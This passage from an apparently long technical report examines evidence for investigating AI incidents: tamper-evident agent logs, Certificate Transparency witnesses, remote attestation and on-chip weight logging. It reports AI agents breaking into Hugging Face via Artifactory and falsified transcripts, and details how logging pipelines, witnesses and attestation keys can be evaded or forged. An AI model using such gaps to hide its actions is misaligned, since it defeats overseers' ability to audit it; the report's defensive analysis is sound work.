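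Sequence numbers make deletions easier to spot. If the log jumps from entry 41 to entry 43, an entry is missing, and under Emirdag's rules the verification fails. Regular "still running" entries also let an investigator distinguish a quiet period from one in which the logger was off. If a logger sends such an entry to an outside party every minute, anyone who cuts the log off at 09:05 has to explain why the outside party received a signal at 09:09. Crashes still cause gaps. Sharif's format requires the logger to record the gap when it resumes, which at least dates the interruption, though the explanation comes from the operator's system.

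### False entries and missing events

These checks cover an entry only after it reaches the logger. If the agent in the four-entry example had uploaded the file through a program that the logger did not monitor, the log would contain three entries, numbered 1 to 3, with correct hashes, an outside timestamp and a "still running" signal every minute. It would pass every check even though the upload was missing, and a log that described the upload falsely would pass too.

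A gap in the sequence numbers appears only if somebody removes a record after it has received a number. If the pipeline (the software that captures the agent's actions) is compromised, it can drop an event before numbering it, leaving no gap. This limits Emirdag's claim that a gap or a timing anomaly gives evidence of suppression "even if the pipeline itself is compromised". Holding the signing key in separate hardware, as Emirdag also recommends, makes records harder to forge but does not recover a dropped event.

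Writing an entry before the action happens gives some protection. The August version of Sharif's draft requires an approval record before a high-risk system changes something outside itself, such as a database, and an outcome record afterwards. If the action crashes the logger or destroys later entries, an investigator can find an approval with no outcome. The March version did not require the earlier record, so an operator could follow it fully and still log an approval only after the action. However, the recording software fills in the "pre-execution" label, so the label alone does not prove when the record was written. An outside timestamp on the record can support the label if another party's log gives a later time for the action.

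Only someone else's record can reveal a missing event, as the mail gateway's did in Zhao's example. *Disclosure Evidence* proposes a similar check for databases, which compares the database's own count of reads with the receipts a gateway issues when programs read data through it. If the database had counted 1,050 reads and the gateway had issued 1,000 receipts, 50 reads would need explaining. The draft concedes that one company often runs both, and that the company could then suppress the database's counts. The company could also write the matching rules so that the difference doesn't count as a mismatch.

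### The 2026 proposals for agent logs

Sharif, Emirdag and several others have published their formats as Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months. Sharif's is labeled "Standards Track", which states the author's intention, but the IETF has given it no formal standing. Emirdag and many others build on a general architecture called SCITT, which does have formal standing. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) published it as a proposed standard in June, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. In SCITT, one party signs a statement, and a separate service enters it in an append-only log and returns a receipt.

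In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents in addition to the group's own. Fifteen have the word "agent" in their titles, and one of those is a notice that its author has given up. The group had adopted none of them. An attempt to form a separate group for the subject has also failed so far. In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a meeting session as a step towards a working group that would develop shared formats for auditing agents across companies. According to the request's history, the IETF declined it on 6 July, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face. A company that wants to keep such logs has many designs to choose from but no agreed one, and investigators would have to learn each company's format.

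The drafts are most useful on who should do the recording. Sharif allows an agent to write its own log at low levels of trust and recommends a separate component, with its own key, at higher ones. Emirdag requires the operator to send its records to an independent custodian that has no stake in the agent's behaviour. If the same organisation is both operator and custodian, the tamper-evidence guarantees are "void", and if a separate operator and custodian collude, they can fabricate or suppress anything.

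Emirdag's design keeps a separate chain for each agent, so complete chains don't show that every agent was registered. If an operator registers only 1,199 of 1,200 agents, all 1,199 chains can still be complete. Hood (2026), in *AGTP-LOG*, proposes a log of agents' creation, status changes and revocation, signed by the platform that issues their identities rather than by the agents. Such a log could give investigators an independent count of agents, provided the platform is honest and nobody can start an agent without it.

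The formats also differ in how much they preserve. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, defines signed records of an agent's conversations, tool calls and reasoning. Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores only their hashes, mainly to protect privacy. If the developer later deletes the transcript, the log will show that a tool call took place but not what the agent sent. A hash also does not always hide short data, although Sharif states that nobody can reverse it. The older internet addressing system has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer can hash them all in minutes and find the match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, and the operator can reveal that value to an investigator later.

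Privacy law also leads Sharif to allow deletions. The operator replaces the deleted record with a marker, called a "tombstone", which keeps the old record's hash so that checking software can accept the break in the chain. An operator could use a tombstone to remove an embarrassing record, but the marker would remain and an investigator could ask about it. In Emirdag's neater design, the chain depends only on a hash of each record's content, so the operator can remove the content without breaking the chain.

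Keeping such a log takes little computing or storage. Sharif estimates that each record takes about 2 milliseconds to hash and sign and up to 2 kilobytes to store. The roughly 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's board would therefore need less than two and a half minutes of computing and up to 140 megabytes, not counting the content itself. Requesting a separate outside timestamp for each would take one to four hours at Sharif's 50 to 200 milliseconds per request, but stamping them in batches avoids most of that. Sharif does not explain how these figures were measured, so they are rough, but they would have to be about a hundred times higher to matter much to a company that trains frontier models.

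*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes the most ambitious solution to missing events. The user, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records, and the service records the request it received, not the agent's account of it. Shared identifiers, passed along with each request, let an auditor join the three sets of records. The draft acknowledges that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if operators in all the roles collude. It also works best with well-behaved agents, since an agent that breaks in with stolen credentials has no reason to pass along an identifier that leads back to its operator. OpenAI and Hugging Face had to match their records through a server's hostname and a storage account instead of shared identifiers.

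## Certificate Transparency and outside witnesses

Website security has relied for about a decade on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Outsiders keep and compare the logs' roots so that operators cannot rewrite the logs unnoticed. The system's track record gives some idea of what similar logs could do for AI incidents.

### The DigiNotar break-in

When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's domain name to a public key. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers trust many authorities, and in 2011 any of them could issue a certificate for any site without the site's owner finding out.

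In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT's final report on the break-in (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem, but it had missed a certificate for Google's subdomains. *DigiNotar Hacked by Black.Spook and Iranian Hackers* (Mikko, 2011) explains that the holder of such a certificate can impersonate Google to anyone whose traffic they can reroute, as a government or a rogue internet provider can. Somebody used DigiNotar's false certificate for weeks against roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, before its contents became public on 28 August.

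Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not say whether there were more. DigiNotar had generally kept its logs on the eight servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore treated suspicious entries as inconclusive and drew no conclusions from their absence. They also found serial numbers on the servers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records. Since nobody could tell the good certificates from the bad, industry standards required every certificate from the affected authorities to be revoked. DigiNotar went bankrupt. In its paper *Operation Black Tulip*, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately to customers or the government.

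### How the system works

Certificate Transparency makes it hard to use a certificate that the public cannot see. Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency*, a guide from a site for people who build such logs, describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. A site's owner asks a certificate authority for a certificate, and the authority checks the owner's right to the domain.
2. The authority sends a "precertificate", with the same information as the final certificate, to several public logs.
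3. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree soon.
4. The authority puts these promises in the final certificate, and the browser rejects the certificate if it carries too few.
5. Monitors, which anyone can run, download the logs and alert site owners to new certificates for their domains.

The logs return a promise of inclusion because proof would have taken too long. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that site owners might have had to wait up to 24 hours for a certificate, an emergency for a live site whose old certificate had expired. A log could break its promise, so Google's Chrome browser began checking promises against the logs in March 2021, according to *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022).

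The fourth step gives certificate authorities a reason to cooperate. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the system's second version and says the aim is for browsers eventually to refuse unlogged certificates, "effectively forcing" authorities to log them all. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* requires a certificate with embedded promises to have them from several logs, run by at least two operators. Browsers enforce such rules even against honest mistakes. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, by the owner of a monitoring company, describes certificates that would not work on Apple devices because they relied on logs Apple had not yet accepted.

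### What the logs caught, and how they fail

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the public logs and announced it four days after it was issued. In the DigiNotar case, seven weeks had passed between the first false certificate and the public exposure of the one for Google. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, traced the Thawte precertificate to internal testing at Symantec. It was valid for one day, and they had no reason to believe that it had put users at risk.

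The logs were most useful for checking Symantec's investigation of itself. Symantec reported 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) recounts in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google then found several more using only the logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec audited again and found 164 more certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Symantec may have reported honestly the first time, but its count was badly wrong, and outsiders could show this without access to its systems.

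Google was the complainant, ran one of the logs and could punish Symantec through its browser, Chrome, but the case did not depend on Google's word. A log run by DigiCert, another certificate authority, also held the google.com entry, and Google sent its later findings to other organisations that decide which authorities to trust, so that they could check the evidence. The main weakness was coverage, because in 2015 Chrome required logging only for "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. Sleevi thought that logging the others might have exposed the problem sooner, and Google made logging compulsory for all new Symantec certificates from June 2016.

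A one-bit error is enough to make a log fail verification. On 30 June 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter calculated a root from the first 65,569,149 entries of a log named Yeti 2022, and it did not match the root the log had signed. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, as he describes in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). He computed the correct hash of that entry, flipped each of its bits in turn, and found that changing one bit gave a value that was in the tree. This is strong evidence of an accident, because replacing the certificate with another would have changed about half of the hash's 256 bits.

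DigiCert could not repair its Yeti2022 log. It would have needed either another certificate with exactly the damaged hash, which nobody knows how to construct, or a new root that contradicted the one it had already signed. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, confirmed that Chrome would retire the log on 21 July. He saw no evidence that DigiCert was at fault and noted that hardware faults or cosmic rays can flip a bit.

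Website users noticed nothing because each certificate also carried promises from other logs. Ayer lists seven earlier failures that were equally harmless to users, and more have occurred since. In July 2025, Chrome retired another DigiCert log because of unrecoverable errors (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

An AI developer with only one log would be in a worse position. If its log failed in the week of an alleged escape, many people would assume a cover-up. Because the certificate was public, Ayer could show that the Yeti fault was a flipped bit, but an investigator could do the same for a secret transcript only if the developer supplied it. Sending every record's hash to two or three separate logs would remove most of this risk.

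### Split views

Monitors can catch a dishonest log operator only if they see the same log as everyone else. In a split view, the operator shows different versions of one log to different people. In the invented agent run from the previous section, the second entry reads "agent contacts outside server". The developer could show that version to a regulator who already knows about the contact, and show the public a version in which the agent "reads a local file". Both versions would have correct hashes and valid signatures, and both could pass consistency checks for years, so only someone who compared their roots would notice the difference.

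Outsiders can exchange roots to look for conflicts, which engineers call gossip, but they may do it too late. Sigsum, a free system for logging signatures, therefore builds the comparison into the log through witnesses. A log sends each witness its latest checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's size and root, with a proof that it extends the last checkpoint the witness signed. If the proof is correct, the witness saves and signs the new checkpoint. If the operator later presents a conflicting version of the log, it can't provide a valid proof, and an honest witness refuses to sign.

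A witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint for each log. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, witnesses don't examine the entries. An honest witness will therefore sign a log that contains false entries, as long as the operator never changes them.

### How many witnesses are enough

Let n be the number of witnesses and k the number of signatures a reader requires before accepting a root. Two conflicting versions of the log need at least 2k signatures between them, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. Honest witnesses never sign both, so a split view is impossible if fewer than 2k − n witnesses are dishonest. The log can keep running with up to n − k witnesses offline.

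With seven witnesses and five required signatures, at least 2 × 5 − 7 = 3 witnesses must sign both versions. The system therefore tolerates two dishonest witnesses, and two may be offline. The choice of k trades one kind of protection for the other:

| Signatures required, out of 7 | Witnesses that must sign both versions | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Offline witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
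| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

A dishonest witness can also refuse to sign, in which case it counts against the last column.

Some rules in use or discussion allow a split view if just one witness is dishonest. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, gives three of five witnesses as an example and shows a test policy that requires two of three. Under either rule, two conflicting versions can each get enough signatures with only one witness signing both. The software developer Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, also requires two of three for a demonstration service that distributes encryption keys. His company, Geomys, runs both the service and one of the witnesses. If Geomys were dishonest, it could get one version signed by itself and Google and another by itself and Mullvad, the third witness.

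Valsorda also discusses a rule that requires signatures from only three of ten witnesses. Two groups of three need not overlap, so even ten honest witnesses could sign conflicting versions. He proposes giving monitors signatures from at least eight of the ten. Because 3 + 8 is more than 10, any group of eight must share a member with any group of three, so honest witnesses cannot sign one version for users and another for monitors.

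The arithmetic assumes that honest witnesses keep a record of what they signed. A witness that loses its data can sign a second version of the log even if its operator is honest. Google warns that it may reset its development witness without notice, so nobody should count a witness like that towards k. A log operator can also hide recent entries by showing someone an old checkpoint with valid witness signatures. To catch this, Valsorda added a check on the times of those signatures to his design.

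### Witness networks and tile-based logs in 2025 and 2026

The software for witnessing works, but few witnesses are ready for production use. As of April 2026, Google offered development and staging witnesses and was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports that, as of November, the operator had tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs at once but had no launch date for its production witness.

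Independence is a larger problem than capacity. The Sigsum project's first published production policy relies on witnesses run by three companies with the same parent, which Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 purpose-built devices called ArmoredWitnesses, but describes the team behind them as a single "reputational unit". The 15 devices could therefore count as one witness in the calculation above.

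The logs have changed faster. Older ones compute a proof on request, while newer, tile-based logs publish the tree as fixed files called tiles, from which the reader's software builds the proof. Any web cache can store and serve these files, which makes the logs cheaper to run. Sigstore, a service for signing software, moved its log to this design in October 2025. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* says that adding an entry now takes a few seconds because the log groups requests, and that built-in witnessing is coming "soon".

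Chrome initially required certificates to also include a promise from at least one older log, in case several of the new ones failed together. By November 2025, DeBlasio (2025) had opened a debate in *Discussion* on removing that requirement. The new design makes it easier for small organisations to run logs, and in October 2025 Google and Apple accepted logs run by IPng Networks. These logs can still fail. For example, IPng had to retire one of its 2026 logs because of a software bug.

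Habit keeps Certificate Transparency concentrated around Google's logs. Chrome stopped requiring a Google-run log in April 2022, but four years later a participant in a discussion of Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026) said that most certificate authorities still seemed to use one.

### Secret records and public commitments

An AI developer's transcripts contain customers' data, trade secrets and, in cases like the Hugging Face attack, working instructions for breaking into computers, so the developer could not publish them as certificate authorities publish certificates. It could instead commit to them by building a Merkle tree of their hashes, sending the root to the witnesses every minute or so, and keeping the text private. This would reveal little more than the number of entries. An investigator who later received a transcript could check it against roots signed before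 anyone made an accusation.

Valsorda's key service similarly stores hashes of users' keys in the public log and the keys themselves in an ordinary database. He saves each key before logging its hash, because if a logged key were missing, nobody could tell whether he had lost it or was hiding a malicious key. AI developers would face the same problem on a larger scale, for example with the parts of transcripts that OpenAI lost to container resets.

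Monitors are also much less useful when a log contains only commitments. Google recognised the false certificate Symantec issued in 2015 because it had Google's name on it. An outsider reading a list of hashes cannot tell which one represents an intrusion, so nobody would discover an undisclosed incident this way. The hashes become useful only once somebody knows to ask for the records behind them.

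Part of Valsorda's design could reduce this problem. His log replaces each email address with a code that only the operator can compute but anyone can verify, and users can request the code for an address and search the log for it. An AI developer could attach a similar code to each outside domain its test agents contact, and reveal the code only to the domain's owner. Services Australia might then have found the access of 18 June within days, instead of learning of it from OpenAI in September. The scheme depends on the developer logging the contact, and it would work poorly with agents that use relays. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so from a sandbox at Modal, so OpenAI's log might have shown only Modal's address.

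### Nobody can refuse an unlogged run

Certificate Transparency works because a false certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, and browsers can reject certificates that haven't been logged. An AI model produces its output whether or not the developer logs the run, and a website that receives a command from an agent usually cannot check whether it was logged. Someone who has stolen the weights would have no reason to log anything. Witnesses can stop a developer from changing its account of the runs it logged, but they give it no reason to log every run.

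A developer could build a partial substitute inside its own network, using a gateway that blocks outgoing traffic or access to the weights unless the request comes with a witnessed log receipt. This would have made the July attack harder if the agents had been unable to get around the gateway, but they had already broken through Artifactory. The developer would also control both the gateway and the log, whereas browser makers are independent of the certificate authorities they police.

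A court, regulator or newspaper could give little weight to a transcript that appeared only after an accusation and had no earlier commitment to support it. Large customers and insurers could require witnessed logs in their contracts. These practices would encourage honest developers to make commitments early, since they would need them to defend themselves against a false alarm. They would do less to prevent false denials, because a developer with something to hide could leave the incriminating run out of the log.

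### Who could serve as a witness

A witness's work is simple. The witness would check the developer's signature and the consistency proof, save the new checkpoint, sign it with a timestamp, and publish the evidence if it received two conflicting versions. It would not have to understand AI or see a transcript, but it would need to protect its signing key, keep its data and stay online for years. The choice of witnesses depends mostly on how willing each candidate would be to cheat.

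Universities last a long time and have little stake in most incidents, although some depend on governments or AI companies for research money. Rival AI companies are useful witnesses because they have a strong motive to expose a competitor. In 2015, the evidence against Symantec was in a log run by DigiCert, a competing certificate seller. But rivals could also stop signing to make a competitor look unreliable, and the whole industry might share an interest in hiding an incident that would bring new laws. Rivals should therefore hold at most two of the seven places, because three could block the log under the five-of-seven rule.

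Foreign institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are harder for a developer's own government to pressure. The developer may dislike reporting to a foreign state, but that state would see only roots, sizes and times. Newspapers could also act as witnesses by printing the 64-character root in each edition. Every reader would see the same root, and anyone replacing it later would have to alter copies in libraries and homes. A printed root doesn't show that the log has only been added to, but anyone could check this later by asking the developer for a consistency proof between the roots in two editions.

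If one government has power over most of the witnesses, they may provide no more assurance than a single witness in a political dispute. Suppose five of the seven are in the developer's country, and the government can order them and the developer to sign. It could then obtain a second version of the log that omits an embarrassing run or adds an escape that never happened, and readers who required five signatures would accept it. The two foreign witnesses could not prevent this, but they could expose it by publishing the earlier checkpoint, because two conflicting checkpoints signed by the developer prove that something went wrong. Even one foreign witness is therefore worth having if it saw the original version and is free to speak.

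Prevention requires spreading the witnesses across more governments. Under the five-of-seven rule, a government with power over three witnesses could help create a split view or stop the log, so no government should have power over more than two. Seven witnesses therefore need at least four governments. Adding witnesses does not reduce that number if the system must tolerate as many dishonest witnesses as offline ones. Tolerating f of each requires 3f + 1 witnesses, and three governments with at most f each can supply only 3f, so a fourth is needed. A network of seven American universities would fail this test even if each ran its server well.

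## Remote attestation and what it says about software

Witnesses can hold a developer to the log it first committed to, but they cannot tell what software wrote that log. Remote attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement about its software, which someone in another country can check without visiting the data centre.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a company runs an agent on a server with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip common in modern servers. When the server starts, a register in the TPM contains only zeros. Software cannot write a value of its choice there. It can only ask the TPM to combine the old value with a new measurement, which is the hash of a piece of software:

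```
PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)
```

PCR stands for "platform configuration register". The formula is the one for a hash chain of log entries, except that the latest hash sits inside a chip, where the operator cannot simply replace it. If the server measures four items as it loads them, the register takes these values in turn:

```
r1 = H(0  || m1)    m1 = hash of the bootloader
r2 = H(r1 || m2)    m2 = hash of the operating system
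r3 = H(r2 || m3)    m3 = hash of the agent software
r4 = H(r3 || m4)    m4 = hash of the model weights
```

Code built into the machine measures the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. Each program then measures the next one before starting it. The TPM relies on these programs to send it the right values, so a doctored operating system could report a false hash for the agent software. But the bootloader measured the operating system before starting it, and the doctored version cannot remove its own hash from the register. An investigator who finds an unknown operating system in the list therefore cannot trust anything measured after it.

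To check the server remotely, a verifier sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce and the register's value with a private key that should never leave the chip. The server returns the signature, the list of measurements and a certificate for the key. The verifier confirms that the certificate leads back to the manufacturer and that the signature covers the right nonce. It then recomputes r4 from the list and compares each measurement with a known good value. Without the nonce, the company could load approved software once, save the signed reply, and send it again later while running something else.

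Most servers don't include the model weights in their measurements unless someone configures them to, but measuring them takes little work. Hashing a terabyte of weights at roughly 2 gigabytes a second takes about eight minutes, and a server can shorten this by hashing pieces in parallel and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the IETF as RFC 9334, defines standard names for the participants. The server, called the "attester", sends "evidence" to the "verifier". The "relying party" acts on the verifier's conclusion. An "endorser", usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and a "reference value provider" supplies the known good hashes.

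One organisation can play several of these roles, which matters in a dispute. Only the company knows what the hash of its agent software should be. If it supplies that value after an accusation, a match shows only that two statements from the same company agree. The company needs to have published the value before the accusation.

The RFC also describes two routes for the evidence. In the "passport" model, the attester gets a result from a verifier and shows it to the relying party. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. An investigator should prefer the background-check model, because under the passport model a company under suspicion could collect many results and show only the favorable ones.

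### Processors and Nvidia's AI chips

A TPM reports on how a machine started but does little to restrain the machine's administrator afterwards. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), by contrast, the processor encrypts a region of memory and prevents the machine's other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing it. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. In each case the processor measures what it loads into the protected region and can produce a signed report.

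AI models mostly run on separate chips called GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify rules on AI, describes Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant hardware because its protected environment is on the AI chip itself. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture. The chip checks the signature on its firmware (its built-in software) as it starts, and sends an attestation report to a TEE in the server's processor for checking. The report covers the GPU's identity, firmware and settings but not the weights, so software in the protected virtual machine has to hash the weights before passing them to the GPU.

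Evidence about an AI workload therefore comes from both the processor and the GPU. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, a test of Google cloud servers with Intel processors and H100s, used separate verification services from Intel and Nvidia. An investigator also has to establish that both reports came from the same server.

According to the survey, these protections do not yet work across several GPUs, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. That limit looks out of date, since Nvidia advertises protection for linked groups of its newer Blackwell chips, but operators may not have turned it on. There seems to be no public count of how many AI clusters run in this confidential mode. Using TEEs on AI chips to verify compliance with rules still needs research and development, in the survey's assessment. After an incident, an investigator should assume that the cluster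 produced no attestations until the company shows otherwise.

### What an investigator could learn

Suppose OpenAI had used a protected virtual machine, outside its agents' sandbox, to run the program that recorded the agents' commands. When it started, this recorder would create a signing key and put the hash of the public key in its attestation report. The hardware would sign the report, tying the key to the measured software. An investigator could then attribute any log entry signed with that key to that version of the recorder, unless the key had leaked.

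Such a record would have exposed the 96 falsified transcripts from July, provided every command passed through the recorder. A hash of the weights would also let outsiders check which of OpenAI's two models powered each agent. They presumably relied on the company's labels for this.

The company must collect attestations before it needs them. A restart clears the TPM's register, so once OpenAI had wiped the compromised machines, an attestation would have described only the replacement software. Attestations collected routinely before the wipe, with their hashes in a witnessed log, would have survived the cleanup.

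Attestation can also leave a record of where a model was able to run. RFC 9334 gives the example of a manufacturer that encrypts a model and releases the key only to devices that pass attestation. If an AI developer did this, the key service's log would list the machines that had received a key. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a system called TALOS that ties each running copy of a program to a single identifier to prevent secret cloning.

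Software with a correct measurement can still behave badly. The Artifactory software that the agents exploited in July was genuine, so its hash could have matched the known-good value throughout the attack. Most measurements cover only what the machine loads, so they miss later changes to the software in memory.

Attestation measurements also cannot show where an instruction came from. The same weights and agent software can summarise a report or break into a server, depending on the text the model receives. If the protected software logs everything the model reads, the log may show the source of the instruction, and attestation supports the log's authenticity. Confirming that particular weights produced a particular output requires running them again, a method that belongs in the discussion of evidence about human instruction.

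### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, combines attestation with a public log. The system handles AI requests that are too demanding for an Apple device, using servers built with Apple's own chips. Apple records the measurements of each production software release in an append-only log that anyone can inspect. Before sending a request, the device checks the servers' attestations against the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers with logged software can read it. Apple also publishes the software images, so researchers can examine the program behind each measurement.

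Like a browser in Certificate Transparency, the iPhone rejects anything unlogged. This partly answers the objection that nobody can refuse an unlogged AI run. A developer's customers could demand attestation before sending it their data, although the target of a break-in still has no such choice.

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute for privacy, so the servers discard a user's data after answering and have no general-purpose logging. After a claimed incident, Apple could show what software its servers had run but would have very little record of what the model did. An AI developer would want attested software that keeps a full record and restricts who can read it.

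Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the servers, so attestation protects users well against a hacker who changes the software on a server, but less well against Apple itself. Apple says that an unaffiliated observer monitors part of its hardware checks, which helps somewhat.

### Chips that remember earlier weights

An attestation describes a machine's state at the time of the verifier's request. If nobody requested one in March, a request in June will not reveal which model the machine was running in March. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes chips that would preserve some of this history so that governments could enforce rules on training large AI models and check one another's compliance.

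Under the proposal, a chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot or hash of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to explain how it produced those weights. Inspectors would later collect the hashes from some chips, ask the developer to account for them, and rerun parts of the training to test the explanation. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

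Inspectors would need to check only a sample of a company's chips. Suppose a fraction f of the chips took part in an undeclared run, and each of those recorded it. The chance that s randomly chosen chips include at least one that took part is about 1 − (1 − f)^s. If f is 1%, a sample of 300 chips has about a 95% chance of exposing the run. The calculation fails if the company can keep the relevant chips off the list inspectors choose from.

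The same records could help investigate a claimed escape. If a chip in someone else's data centre had recorded a hash that matched part of a company's model, that would be strong evidence that a copy had run there. But a large model is spread over many chips, each holding a part, or "shard", of the weights. Investigators would have to divide their own copy in the same way and store the numbers in the same format before any hashes could match. A little further training would also change the hashes. Full snapshots would still let investigators compare two similar models, but would give the weights to anyone who held them.

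Nobody seems to have put such chips into service. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates on-chip weight logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away. It estimates that methods for proving how a developer trained the recorded weights would take one to three years. The report suggests trying the logging on existing chips, though it would be more secure on better-protected ones.

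*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a related idea, in which hardware would sign certificates for the workloads it runs. The paper notes that an operator could cheat by deleting or hiding certificates, and that a malicious processor could send unlogged instructions to an AI chip that otherwise follows the rules. Owners can often turn off secure boot, the check that stops unsigned software from loading. A firmware update could probably remove that option, but hardware makers have tried this before and left exploitable flaws.

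Other research avoids relying on the chip's own reports. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current into an Nvidia H200. It cites recordings that include training hidden within a declared service to users. A current sensor needs no signing key from the chip's manufacturer, although somebody still has to vouch for the sensor. Its readings may help an inspector distinguish training from ordinary use, but they are unlikely to identify which weights were loaded.

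### Attestation keys taken from real hardware

Attestation depends on private keys staying inside the hardware. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that threaten this assumption: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the server and use an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

The attacks are cheap. Battering RAM, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) spent less than $1,000 on the device in *TEE.fail*, compared with about $170,000 for equipment in earlier work. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap costs about as much as TEE.fail and takes under 45 minutes,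 while TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail extended the attack to current Intel and AMD systems.

A key from a fully updated Intel machine let Chuang and colleagues sign false reports about software that had never run under protection. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements, according to the Ritual engineer, and still passed Intel's standard verification at the highest trust level.

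The researchers also defeated Nvidia's attestation without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own while running AI programs with no TEE protection. They explained in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* that Nvidia's system relies on a protected virtual machine in the processor as its anchor of trust. A false report from the processor could therefore make two unrelated machines look like one.

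Intel replied to the first two attacks that it had never promised its memory encryption would fully protect against someone with physical access, and cited a 2021 document that said so. It did not plan to list the problem in the public catalogue of security flaws, but it recommended a setting on newer processors that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's position did not change after *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said an update to the processor's internal code could not fix the memory encryption.

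In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also put physical attacks out of scope and announced no fixes. But in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it offered updates for a different flaw that required physical access, even though it considered that flaw out of scope too.

The chip makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a well-guarded data centre. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. But some users expected more protection. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), a performance study, described a TEE as preventing tampering even by the hardware's physical owner. That protection matters in a dispute over an AI incident because the owner may be the party under suspicion.

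The owner may therefore be able to forge the machine's reports. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a government could carry out its attack without leaving a trace. The Ritual engineer replies that an attacker at a large cloud company would have to get past guards and cameras, and that the people involved might talk. This is a fair point about outsiders, but it applies less to a developer that owns the data centre and employs its guards.

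A remote hacker cannot install a device on a circuit board, and neither can an AI agent that can only send commands over a network. So attestation is still useful evidence that neither of them replaced the recording software, provided nobody has leaked them a key. It is much weaker evidence against a claim that the company itself fabricated the record.

Forged attestation could also support a false alarm. A person could extract a key from a server they own and use it to sign a report that a company's secret model was loaded there. They would need the hash of the weights but not the weights themselves, and the company might have published the hash as a commitment. A journalist who checked the signature would find it valid. The journalist could better test the claim by asking the person for the supposed copy's answers to new questions and comparing them with the real model's answers.

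### Linking a report to a known machine

Even when the keys are genuine, attestation depends on trusting the manufacturer. A verifier accepts a report because Intel, AMD or Nvidia has vouched for the chip, and a manufacturer with the right keys could vouch for a chip that does not exist. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep enough key material that a government could demand it, but calls this speculative.

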